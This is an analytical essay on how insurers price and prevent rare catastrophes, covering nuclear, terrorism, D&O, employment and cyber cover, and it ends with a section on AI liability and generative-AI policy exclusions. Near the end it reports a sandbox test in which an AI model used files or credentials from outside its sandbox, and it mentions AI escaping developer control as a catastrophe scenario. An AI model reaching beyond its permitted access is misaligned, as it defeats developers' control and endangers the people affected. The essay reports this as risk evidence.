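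Two of the most important numbers in the formula came from judgment. Records of large fires suggested that losses above $5 million should account for well under half of the total. Engineers and underwriters thought radioactive contamination made very large losses more likely in a nuclear accident than in an ordinary fire, so the committee settled on half. It had no large nuclear losses to check the numbers against.

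The modification applied equally to every American plant in the pools, whatever its own losses, so it didn't reward a plant for being safer than the rest. In McClure's example, a plant that avoided a 1 million dollar fire would have lowered the modification by about 0.033. If its premium was 300,000 dollars, it would have saved 10,000 dollars a year, but so would a careless plant with the same premium.

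McClure's reason was that rating each plant on its own record would either have made its premium swing wildly or have hardly changed it. The same figures support this. Twenty years of premiums at 300,000 dollars come to 6 million, which would give the plant's record of excess losses a credibility of about 1%, too little to change the premium much. But if its normal losses counted in full, one 3 million dollar fire would double its premium for ten years, while a plant without any losses would pay half the basic rate, and most of the difference would be due to luck.

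### How the prices compared with the accidents

An outsider can work backwards from a premium to the accident rate at which the insurer would break even. Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, did this in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers were charging 1,000 dollars a year for each million dollars of cover above 40 million, and expenses took 42% of that. With the remaining 580 dollars, they would break even if the yearly chance of paying out the million were 580 in a million, or about 1 in 1,700. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* applied the same method to every layer of cover.

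| Layer of cover | Premium per million | Left for claims | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million | 32,500 | 18,850 | 1 in 53 |
| 2nd to 5th million | 16,250 | 9,425 | 1 in 106 |
| 6th to 10th | 6,500 | 3,770 | 1 in 265 |
| 11th to 20th | 3,250 | 1,885 | 1 in 530 |
| 21st to 40th | 1,625 | 943 | 1 in 1,060 |
| 41st to 95th | 1,000 | 580 | 1 in 1,700 |

*Liability premiums in dollars for a typical reactor in 1973. The last column is the yearly chance of a loss that reaches the layer.*

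Two years later the government published a much lower estimate in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, often called the Rasmussen report after its author, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study acknowledged that accident risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured". Rasmussen's team listed the failures that could start an accident and multiplied the probabilities of the further failures needed to make it serious. As Wood points out, no one can be sure such a list is complete, and any sequence missing from it makes the total too low.

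By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Wood put the damage claims at 25 million dollars, for which the table gives a break-even chance of 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years was 38%. The *Reactor Safety Study* had implied a rate of 1 in 33,000 for an accident of this size, which makes the chance only 1.5%. One accident cannot establish the true rate, but this one was about 25 times more likely under the rate implied by the insurers' prices than under the study's. The claims eventually rose to 71 million dollars, but even the rate in the last row of the table gives a 25% chance.

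Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, used a fuller version of the method for the NRC:

p = R·F·(1 − N) / (S·A).

*R* is the premium, *N* is the share of it that goes on expenses, and *S* is the most the insurer can pay. *F* is the proportion of expected claims that comes from losses of that size, and *A* allows for profit, investment income and refunds. When *F* and *A* are both 1, the calculation is the same as Denenberg's.

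Trout reports that the study put the insurers' implied rate of serious core damage at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, against 1 in 20,000 in the Rasmussen report, and regards this as telling evidence of the insurers' foresight. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the premiums dated from 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident. Chernick and colleagues counted one such accident in 517 reactor-years at the most common type of reactor, so the insurers could have reached a rate close to 1 in 400 from the accident record alone. The premiums of 1973 are a fairer test of foresight because insurers set them before the accident.

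Wood stresses that no insurer need have believed the chance was 1 in 1,700. The calculation assumes that the pools made only normal profits and wanted no extra payment for bearing risk, and both assumptions are doubtful. The manager of the pools said that no company would tie up its resources for less than 1,000 dollars per million, the same minimum that Butler had described fourteen years earlier. The last row of the table may therefore reflect the price of capital more than the insurers' view of reactor risk. If so, the insurers came closer to the truth than the government partly because they refused to charge less than that minimum.

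Later records cover near misses as well as accidents. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) reports the NRC staff's review of events from 1969 to 1990. For each event, such as a fire or a failed pump, analysts estimated the chance that it would have led to core damage. They added up these chances for each year and divided by the number of reactor-years. A few serious events dominated the totals for the 1970s. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accounted for 93% of the 1975 total, and a loss of cooling water at Rancho Seco in California for 86% of the 1978 total. Nothing as serious happened in the 1980s, and the yearly totals fell substantially.

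Trout cites this work as showing that the insurers' figure was more accurate than Rasmussen's, and for the 1970s it probably was. But the NRC's staff warned that the absolute level of their estimates was very uncertain, and American reactors have run for more than 4,000 further reactor-years without another meltdown. A rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year would have produced about ten. Reactors evidently became much safer, so a premium that suited the 1970s would have been far too high by the 1990s. An insurer with no claims in either decade could have learned this only from evidence other than claims.

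### Terrorism and the COVID-19 pandemic

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout notes that they continued to do so even after earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of September 11 cost insurers 32.5 billion dollars, the largest insured loss up to that time. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The risk to the airport had surely not risen that much overnight. Insurers had previously left the risk out of their prices, and now they were short of capital and feared another attack.

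Life insurers came through the 2020 pandemic fairly well. They had long used records of past epidemics to estimate how many policyholders a new one might kill, and European rules already required them to hold capital for it. Property insurers that sold business interruption cover, which replaces a firm's income when it has to close, took heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

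Trout concludes that insurers price dangers competently when they recognise them, even with little data, and fail when a danger has never occurred to them. These two cases are easier to tell apart after a loss. Terrorism, for example, was already a known danger before the attacks of September 11, 2001. A profitable record is also weak evidence that an insurer has priced a rare risk correctly, since free terrorism cover would have looked harmless on September 10.

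Unlike insurers covering terrorism, the nuclear insurers had worked out the most they could lose. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (1968) lists the ordinary policies that excluded nuclear damage, including fire, homeowner's, car damage, plate glass and boiler policies. Companies that joined the pools insisted on these exclusions so that one accident could not bring them claims under several policies at once. Terrorism losses were not limited in this way, so a single attack produced claims for buildings, lost income, injured workers and aircraft, often against the same insurer, and nobody had added up the possible claims beforehand.

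### Substitutes for loss data

Engineers can compare the risks of plants even when there are no accidents to study. Experts who disagreed by a factor of 10,000 about how likely a meltdown is could still agree that a containment shell reduces the harm from a meltdown and that a reactor in a desert threatens fewer people. Their judgment is therefore much better for ranking plants and choosing precautions than for setting the overall price. But a mistaken ranking can go unnoticed for decades because too few accidents happen to expose it.

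Near misses supply some of the missing evidence. If one reactor shuts down automatically four times a year and another twice, they will have about 40 and 20 shutdowns in a decade, a gap that luck alone would rarely produce. An insurer could use that gap to tell the plants apart, which it could never do from claims. The comparison is useful only if the plant with more shutdowns is also more likely to melt down. The NRC's staff found that shutdowns and the estimated chance of core damage both fell from 1984 to 1990, but over only seven years the two declines may be unconnected. Minor events also continued at a fairly constant rate while the serious ones disappeared, so a simple count of incidents would have missed most of the improvement.

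Near misses can also help set the overall price, but only after someone has used a model to estimate how close each one came to disaster.

Engineering models like Rasmussen's estimate how often a rare accident will happen from the rates of more common failures. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in ten years and its backup fails to start one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, the plant loses cooling once in 1,000 years. If 5% of pump failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a fire in a shared cable room, the plant loses cooling about once in 170 years. Pumps fail often enough for engineers to measure some of these rates, but a model of catastrophic AI accidents would largely lack such data. Even with good data, the estimate will be too low if the engineers overlook a shared cause such as the fire.

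Such a model is most useful for comparing precautions. An engineer can move the backup's cables to another room in the model and see how much the risk falls, and the answer may be roughly right even if the estimate of overall risk is wrong. GAO, the US government's auditor, thought the NRC was making reasonable use of these methods, but cautioned that they should not be the sole or primary basis for its decisions because there had been so few real accidents to inform them.

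Insurers price hurricane and earthquake coverage with catastrophe models, which combine the physical hazard with the insurer's own policies. For hurricanes, the model generates perhaps 10,000 years of simulated storms that resemble those in weather records. It runs each storm across a map of the insured buildings, estimates the damage to each building, and applies the deductibles and limits. The average yearly loss gives the overall price. The loss in the hundredth-worst year is the amount that the insurer has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in a given year, and is a common guide to how much capital it needs. The model can also estimate the savings from stronger roofs.

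These models work best where a well-understood physical process links small events to large ones. Terrorists choose their targets and adapt to defences, so past attacks are a poorer guide to future ones. Trout says that a market for terrorism models developed after 2001 and that underwriters consider them very uncertain but better than nothing. Trout also lists two estimates of what a catastrophic cyberattack would cost American insurers. The first, from 2019, was based on a set of scenarios and came to 23.8 billion dollars. The second, from 2023, was 30 billion dollars for a loss expected once in 250 years. The estimates are close, but this is only mildly reassuring because modellers can share the same assumptions.

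A policy limit lets the insurer decide how much capital to hold without knowing how large an accident could be, but only if it caps everything the insurer might owe. Butler explains that courts had sometimes treated what an insurer considered one accident as two and made it pay the limit twice, so the nuclear pools sold a single limit for the whole life of the policy, which every claim reduced. They also deducted the cost of investigating and contesting claims from the limit, because radiation injuries might take decades to appear and claims for them could be very expensive to contest.

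Each company in a pool promised only a fixed share, and reinsurers abroad took about a third of the total. McClure remarked in 1968 that contamination in Iowa might cost an insurer in Australia a very small sum. The pools did not need to know whether a meltdown would do $100 million of harm or $7 billion, because they would pay $60 million either way. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 left the next $500 million to the government and barred victims from suing for anything beyond that.

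## Why some insurers do little to prevent harm

A lack of data cannot be the only reason some insurers neglect prevention. Nuclear insurers inspect reactors closely even though they have hardly any claims to learn from. Insurers of company directors have far more claims, but most pay little attention to how their clients' executives behave. An insurer may neglect prevention because a rival would get the benefit, because strict requirements would drive clients away, or because its policies leave the worst losses with someone else. It also sometimes costs an insurer less to reduce claims through legal work than through engineering.

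### Directors' and officers' insurance

When executives mislead investors and the share price collapses, shareholders often sue. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for the executives' lawyers and settlements. Almost all American public companies buy it, according to *Changing Guards* (Verstein 2022).

Baker and Griffith, in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, give three reasons why one might expect these insurers to monitor companies. Monitoring would limit the moral hazard that the cover creates. It would also give shareholders a benefit beyond spreading risk, which they can already do by owning shares in many companies. And because insurers have their own money at stake, they should monitor better than advisers who don't.

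Researchers interviewed brokers, underwriters and others in the market for directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance, and found that insurers neither required nor provided loss prevention. Insurance Journal (2007) adds that the insurers did not manage lawsuits against their clients and let clients choose their own lawyers. *Failed Governance* (2018), a review essay on a later book by the same researchers, reports their finding that premiums did not vary with risk. An insurer that monitored its clients would have good reason to advertise it, so the interviews are fairly strong evidence that few monitored them.

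Baker and Griffith trace the problem partly to managers buying the policy for their own protection while shareholders pay for it. Suppose one insurer charges $2 million a year with no conditions, and another charges $1.5 million but requires the board to review the chief executive's riskiest deals. Shareholders might prefer the second policy, but the chief executive may well choose the first, because the review would limit the executive's freedom and the savings would go to shareholders.

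Verstein offers a different explanation. The insurer and the company expect to deal with each other for years, so the insurer can ignore even terrible management and recover its loss from a large settlement through higher premiums. In principle those premiums should discourage misconduct, much as experience rating does, but the shareholders pay them, perhaps after the executives responsible have left.

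Verstein would make companies change their D&O insurer at regular intervals, so that each insurer had to bear its own losses. But an insurer has little reason to pay for improvements that take years to work if it is certain to lose the client soon.

The cover may also attract lawsuits. *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds* (Siegelman and Parchomovsky, 2020) describes how insurance can lead outsiders to cause losses, for example by suing executives in the hope of collecting from their insurer. A deductible does little to stop this, because the person suing does not pay it.

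### Competition for clients

Suppose the chemical plant's insurer spends 1 million dollars on a study that shows the owner how to cut expected losses by 400,000 dollars a year at no further cost. If the plant stays for five years at the same premium, the insurer saves 2 million dollars, for a net gain of 1 million. If the plant moves to a rival after one year, the insurer loses 600,000 dollars and the rival benefits from the lower risk. The insurer also loses some of its savings if it has to lower its premium to match a rival's offer and keep the plant.

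The insurer could charge the plant for the study, but an owner who does not know what the study will find may refuse to pay. Insurers could also share the cost, as American car insurers do with their crash tests, but sharing is harder when each insurer hopes to gain an advantage from what it knows.

Insurers that make strict demands may lose clients to competitors. Several lawyers, investigators and insurers told Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023) that cyber insurers hesitated to demand the findings of investigations into computer break-ins because they might lose business. The findings would have helped insurers price their policies, but clients could easily find an insurer that did not ask for them.

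A lax insurer may look successful for a long time if the harm develops slowly. Workers who breathed asbestos dust in the 1950s and 1960s brought very costly lawsuits decades later. Trout notes a suggestion that underwriters may deliberately charge too little for such risks, because they get credit for the sales now and leave the claims to their successors.

### Caps and exclusions

A policy limit weakens an insurer's incentive to prevent very large losses, as ANI's limit does for reactor accidents. An exclusion removes the insurer's incentive to prevent the excluded losses.

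A solvent company still has reason to prevent its own losses when its policy caps or excludes them, because it bears whatever the insurer doesn't pay. But neither the company nor its insurer has enough reason to prevent harm that neither will pay for, as when a cyberattack mostly harms the company's customers and bankrupts the company. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many cyber insurers now exclude attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure, which are among the most harmful kinds.

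### Reducing liability instead of harm

A liability insurer pays for claims, and a client can reduce the number or cost of its claims without doing less harm. Some employers, for example, discourage injured workers from claiming. Trout mentions a firm that destroys the records of its negligence, and considers this kind of tactic the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail.

Suppose an employer's insurer expects to pay 1 million dollars a year in discrimination claims. A training programme costing 300,000 dollars would prevent 40% of the incidents and save the insurer 400,000 dollars. Legal advice costing 50,000 dollars would halve the average payout and save 500,000 dollars. The insurer gains more from the advice, so it pays for that first. Because each incident then costs half as much, the training would save only 200,000 dollars, which is less than its price. The insurer no longer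 has a financial reason to fund the training, even though the legal advice does not prevent any discrimination.

In 1991, American insurers began selling employment practices liability insurance, which pays for claims of discrimination, sexual harassment and wrongful dismissal. More than 55 insurers offered it by 2012. *Legal Intermediaries* (Talesh, 2015) examines what they told employers. Talesh attended four national conferences over two years, interviewed 29 people there for five to thirty minutes each, and analysed webinars, policies and loss prevention manuals.

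Speakers at the conference panels and webinars generally said that the law was vague and lawsuits almost inevitable. One webinar presenter said that an employer with 100 staff could expect a lawsuit every three years. The speakers then recommended insurance and the services that came with it, which included staff training, telephone advice, model handbooks and audits of the employer's practices.

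Talesh concludes that these services may sometimes make workplaces fairer and at other times only make claims easier to defend against. A written complaints procedure, for instance, can help an employee stop a harasser, but it can also help the employer in court even when nobody has followed it. Talesh has no data on what employers did with the advice, so the study cannot show whether discrimination rose or fell.

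The policies sometimes weakened the law. Courts award punitive damages to punish a wrongdoer, and about 25 states forbid insurance for such damages or for intentional wrongs. Talesh found that most insurers covered punitive damages anyway. Some policies did so through a clause that applies the law of whichever state allows the cover. An employer with this cover has less reason to fear a penalty that lawmakers meant it to pay itself.

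### What cyber insurers ask of their clients

Cyber insurance is probably the best modern test of whether insurers can make firms safer, because the American government hoped insurers would do so. The market grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people about thefts of their personal data. Many of those people sued, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. Later policies also covered ransom demands and other costs of an attack.

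In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, officials and companies expected insurers to learn from their claims which defences worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their advice every year, much faster than a regulator could change its rules.

Cyber insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires about whether a company encrypts its data, installs software updates promptly and has a plan for responding to an attack. Many insurers also ask about multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Some refuse cover without it.

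An honest answer can still mislead the insurer. A company might protect 1,000 accounts in this way but forget 20 old ones that former staff used. It would answer yes, but an attacker needs only one of the 20. A boiler inspector could find thin plates by striking them with a hammer, but a comparable examination of a large company's network takes extensive testing by specialists. Most insurers do not have such specialists, and an insurer trying to win customers in a growing market will tend to avoid the expense.

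Most cyber insurers therefore base the premium on a company's revenue and industry. If two hospitals of the same size pay the same premium and one spends an extra 500,000 dollars a year on security, that hospital gets no discount for it. It still has reason to avoid paying its deductible and damaging its reputation, but its premium, like the chemical plant's flat premium, gives it no further reason to spend more on security.

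### The ransomware losses

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Claims for such attacks rose steeply in 2019 and 2020, which surprised insurers. Insurers then raised premiums sharply, and Schwarcz and Wolff see this as a sign of how little insurers knew about predicting or preventing the attacks. One underwriter told Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods that after the 2020 losses, the insurer had rebuilt its ransomware model mostly from the underwriter's own understanding, without real data.

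Even good data on past attacks would have gone out of date quickly, because criminals look for a new way in when companies close the old one. Boiler hazards do not adapt to safety measures in this way. Insurance may also have encouraged the criminals. Siegelman and Parchomovsky argue that kidnap insurance can raise ransoms and attract kidnappers, though they concede that the evidence of cause and effect is not robust. The same reasoning could apply to ransomware.

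The losses did make some insurers more demanding. Cover became harder to get, so a client that disliked an insurer's questions had fewer alternatives. Some people in the industry told Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods that insurers were therefore reconsidering how much information they could insist on.

Commentators disagree about whether insurers have improved their clients' cybersecurity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' anxiety about cyberattacks in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers have done little to strengthen their clients' security. Insurers' requirements probably persuaded some companies to adopt multi-factor authentication sooner, because companies had to say they used it to get cover. But companies also had other reasons to adopt it, such as the growing theft of passwords.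 To measure the insurers' contribution, a researcher would have to compare companies whose insurer began to require multi-factor authentication with similar companies whose insurer did not.

One cyberattack can also hit thousands of an insurer's clients at once. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by selling policies in different regions, but companies everywhere use the same few operating systems and cloud providers. Insurers have responded by limiting how much cyber cover they sell and by asking the government to share the largest losses. These measures protect insurers from bankruptcy but do not make clients' computers harder to attack.

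### Why the lessons of a breach go unwritten

Insurers could learn much from the specialists who investigate breaches. But lawyers usually direct these investigations, because American law often lets a company keep confidential what consultants tell its lawyers. Insurers encouraged this practice because they saw lawsuits as the first thing to control. In 2015, the average company that suffered a data breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs, more than it spent on finding and investigating the breach.

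Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators from 2020 to 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Many lawyers also limited written recommendations, because a client that failed to follow one would look negligent in court.

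Several lawyers blamed a 2020 court decision that forced the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report. One said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the decision and at most 25% did afterwards. The lawyers' fear of disclosure has some basis. *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider* (Greenwald, 2025) discusses twelve cases since 2015, and in nine of them courts made companies disclose their consultants' material. The companies that kept it confidential had run two separate investigations, one for their lawyers and one to fix the problem. Most of the lawyers interviewed thought this was too expensive.

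Even when investigators wrote reports, insurers almost never saw them. They usually got a telephone call with the lawyer instead, and one insurer compared the result to "a game of telephone". An insurance broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs.

Insurers mostly accepted the lack of written reports because they also pay for the lawsuits. Suppose a report would help a client prevent $200,000 of future losses but add $500,000 to the expected cost of settling with its customers. An insurer that pays for both would rather have no report. An uninsured company would make the same choice, so the fault lies partly in the law. But an insurer has an additional reason to want the report, because it could use the findings to protect its other clients. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) likewise points out that an investigation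 should help the wider community avoid similar attacks.

One insurer told the interviewers that in most cases insurers did not know how to read the reports. Underwriters, who set prices, were more interested in them than claims staff were. These interviews cannot show how common each practice is, but the lawyers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little they wrote down.

One foreign insurer, however, refused to pay a claim until it received the report, and another insurer had drafted a policy requiring clients to share all such reports. The payment card industry already has a stricter rule. If thieves steal card data, a certified investigator must examine the breach and send the findings to the industry's standards council. A shop that accepts cards cannot avoid this rule by changing insurers, which may be why it works where a single insurer's request does not.

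Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose that the law keep investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, and in return require companies to disclose specific technical evidence. Congress has moved some way towards having the government collect the information. In 2022, ten years after the government asked how to expand cyber insurance, Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks.

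### Abraham and Schwarcz's argument

Abraham and Schwarcz see insurers that do little to prevent harm as typical, because they think insurers mostly just limit the moral hazard they create. They do not count a deductible even as a way to limit moral hazard, because a firm that pays the first 1 million dollars of every loss is careful about that million because it is uninsured.

Trout thinks this is partly right but misleading, since people do not respond to cover in exact proportion to its size. Even a small deductible may make a manager think about a risk they would have ignored under full cover.

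Abraham and Schwarcz then argue that insurers face serious obstacles to going further. They fail to coordinate with each other, charge too little in order to gain customers, and sometimes help clients tick boxes or conceal information. Abraham and Schwarcz do not say that insurance is harmful overall, because it still spreads risk and compensates victims. Their worry is that legislators will require insurance against police misconduct, gun violence or AI accidents in the belief that insurers will prevent the harm. (Schwarcz also co-wrote both of the cyber studies, so they are not an independent confirmation of the argument.)

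Much of the evidence in insurers' favour, including the studies of experience rating and of Michigan's fuel tanks, compares one kind of insurance with another, so it does not show whether people are safer with insurance than without it. Trout cites a study in which American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Those drivers were already insured, so the monitoring may only have undone some of the moral hazard that insurance had created.

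Texas's bond requirement for oil and gas wells comes closer to the comparison Abraham and Schwarcz want, because many producers had no cover before it. After it took effect, firms leaving the industry abandoned far fewer wells. But a producer must repay the surety for any claim it pays, so a bond creates less moral hazard than insurance. The result shows that a private company with money at stake can improve safety, but it doesn't show that an ordinary liability policy would have done as well.

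Whether insurers improve safety depends mostly on how careful firms were before they were insured. Small fuel stations and Victorian boiler owners had so little to fear from harming others that insurance could hardly make them less careful, so insurers' inspections and risk-based prices probably improved safety overall. For large, solvent companies that understand their risks, Abraham and Schwarcz are probably right that insurers mostly make up for the care these companies stop taking once they are insured.

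### What the more active insurers have in common

Ben-Shahar and Logue's article contains part of an answer to Abraham and Schwarcz, although it was written ten years earlier. They point out that an insurer can gain savings and new customers by preventing losses, and that a client's willingness to accept precautions helps the insurer to recognise a good risk. This last benefit makes insurers more willing to offer safety programmes, but it also means that their safest clients may have been safe already.

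These incentives should exist in every market, so they cannot explain why some insurers do much more to prevent harm than others. Trout looks for the explanation in differences in the clients, the risk, the type of insurer and the market.

| Market | Can the insurer see the precautions? | Who insures | Can a client cut claims without cutting harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to nuclear plants | Yes, by inspection | One mutual | Hardly, since the damage is to its own plant |
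| Fuel tanks in Michigan | Yes, from the tank's age and design | Competing companies | With difficulty, since soil tests reveal leaks |
| Cyberattacks | Only partly, from questionnaires | Competing companies | Yes, by leaving findings unwritten |
| Employment claims | Written policies, but not daily conduct | Competing companies | Yes, by preparing a better defence |

Insurers put more effort into preventing harm at large commercial clients than among consumers and small businesses, because an inspection costs about the same to arrange but a large client has far more insured. Prevention is also easier when clients resemble each other. An engineer can often apply lessons from one reactor at the next, whereas the computer networks of a hospital and a shipping company may have little in common.

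Trout expects specialised insurers, mutuals and insurers that sell high-limit catastrophe policies to do the most to prevent harm. An insurer that could lose a large part of its capital in one accident cannot wait to learn from claims, so it has to study the danger first. A market with few insurers also lets each one keep more of the benefit from its research.

The Michigan tanks suggest that even competing insurers with many small clients can make those clients safer, at least where losses are frequent and insurers can judge the risk cheaply.

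Trout also favours strict liability that clearly falls on one party. If a firm must pay whenever its plant harms someone, its insurer gains little from collecting evidence that the firm behaved reasonably, and more from preventing the accident. Clear rules help less if the firm can conceal that it caused the harm. The law also has to be reasonably stable, because an insurer cannot tell which precautions will save it money if it does not know which harms courts will make it pay for in ten years.

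## The missing loss data on catastrophic AI accidents

Insurers already receive claims for routine losses caused by AI, such as when a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, a developer trains a model on copyrighted books, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) makes a costly mistake. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that such losses are mounting at major insurers. But no insurer has had a claim for an AI catastrophe, such as an epidemic that terrorists started with an AI model's help, or an AI system that escaped its developer's control and wrecked computer networks.

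Insurers can price many routine losses from AI because, as Trout points out, they already know what a copyright lawsuit or a public scandal costs. But a thousand settled chatbot disputes would reveal almost nothing about the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, just as small fires at nuclear plants revealed little about the chance of a meltdown.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Until 2026, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so a company's ordinary liability policy might pay if its AI system hurt someone. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares it to the "silent" cover for hacking that insurers found in their policies about twenty years ago. Insurers responded by excluding hacking from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

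The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of three of them.

| Form | Cover it changes | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
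|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

*Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as libel.*

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Verisk took this from definitions by government bodies and insurance regulators, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusions apply to any harm "arising out of" such a system, so if an engineer asks a chatbot to check a calculation for a balcony that later collapses, the insurer may argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI. Courts will also have to decide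 what counts as a response. A factory camera that uses AI to pass or reject parts creates no text or images, but an insurer could call its decision a response.

Some insurers write their own definitions. A presenter quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026* warned that the wording could exclude "any loss where AI played a role".

Nobody knows yet how many policies contain these exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no replacement cover from state-licensed insurers. But insurers file their forms state by state, so one company can account for many records, and a company that has filed an exclusion does not have to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that it might not become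 clear how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal. In September a think tank's study found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

Industry leaders disagree about how to handle AI risks. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, argues that underwriters who could not exclude AI might refuse to insure some businesses at all. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Evan Greenberg, who runs the insurer Chubb, thinks the industry can treat AI much as it has treated earlier new risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). McMullin expects some insurers to keep the risk and charge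 extra for it.

Insurance does little for safety when a policy excludes AI losses or doesn't mention them. An insurer has no reason to prevent losses it has excluded. If it covers AI without realizing it, as American insurers once covered terrorism, it neither charges for the risk nor asks about precautions.

### Who sells AI cover, and what developers hold

A few specialist insurers and start-ups sell insurance designed for AI or help other insurers price it. Trout names Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Their main customers are young companies selling AI products to large firms that don't yet trust them, so the insurance works partly as a warranty. It covers routine failures, and Trout writes that insurers don't want to sell policies that explicitly cover AI catastrophes.

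The best public evidence about a frontier AI developer's own insurance comes from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus. Anthropic told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole industry, to cover (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Insurers might also lack the expertise to cover one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

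Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one. Anthropic's warning that its insurance may fall short is more believable because its policies did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic has also given indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses, with no upper limit. In doing so it acts as an insurer itself, but without an insurer's spread of unrelated risks.

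Trout writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can buy enough cover, because the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against them deter insurers. Google and Microsoft insure themselves partly through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. The parent bears a captive's losses, so using one adds no outsider with money at stake who might insist on precautions.

Developers can still pay for a great deal of harm themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand but also roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. For comparison, Trout puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion worldwide and that of the coronavirus pandemic at about $16 trillion in the United States alone.

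If Anthropic were liable for another NotPetya, it would resemble the rich uninsured chemical firm, which had good reason to buy the shut-off system. But even one of the richest start-ups in history would be judgment-proof for a pandemic that did $16 trillion of harm. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 1 in 100,000 would prevent an expected $160 million of harm a year, but it would save a company with $131 billion only about $1.3 million.

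### Why waiting for claims will not help

Insurers usually handle missing loss data by starting with a cautious price and correcting it as claims come in. Boiler insurers did this successfully for ordinary explosions. The method would work badly for AI even if accidents were fairly common, because developers replace their models quickly.

Anthropic launched its Claude Mythos 5 model in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its testers put both models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with some of the barriers deliberately removed. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If an insurer had based its price on the earlier model's record, that price would have been badly wrong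 five months later, and the next model could just as easily be worse.

An AI insurer that followed the timetable of workers' compensation insurers would set a December 2026 premium using accidents from mid-2022 to mid-2025. That period starts before ChatGPT's release and ends before any of the models now on sale existed. The insurer could use a shorter period, but would have even fewer accidents to count.

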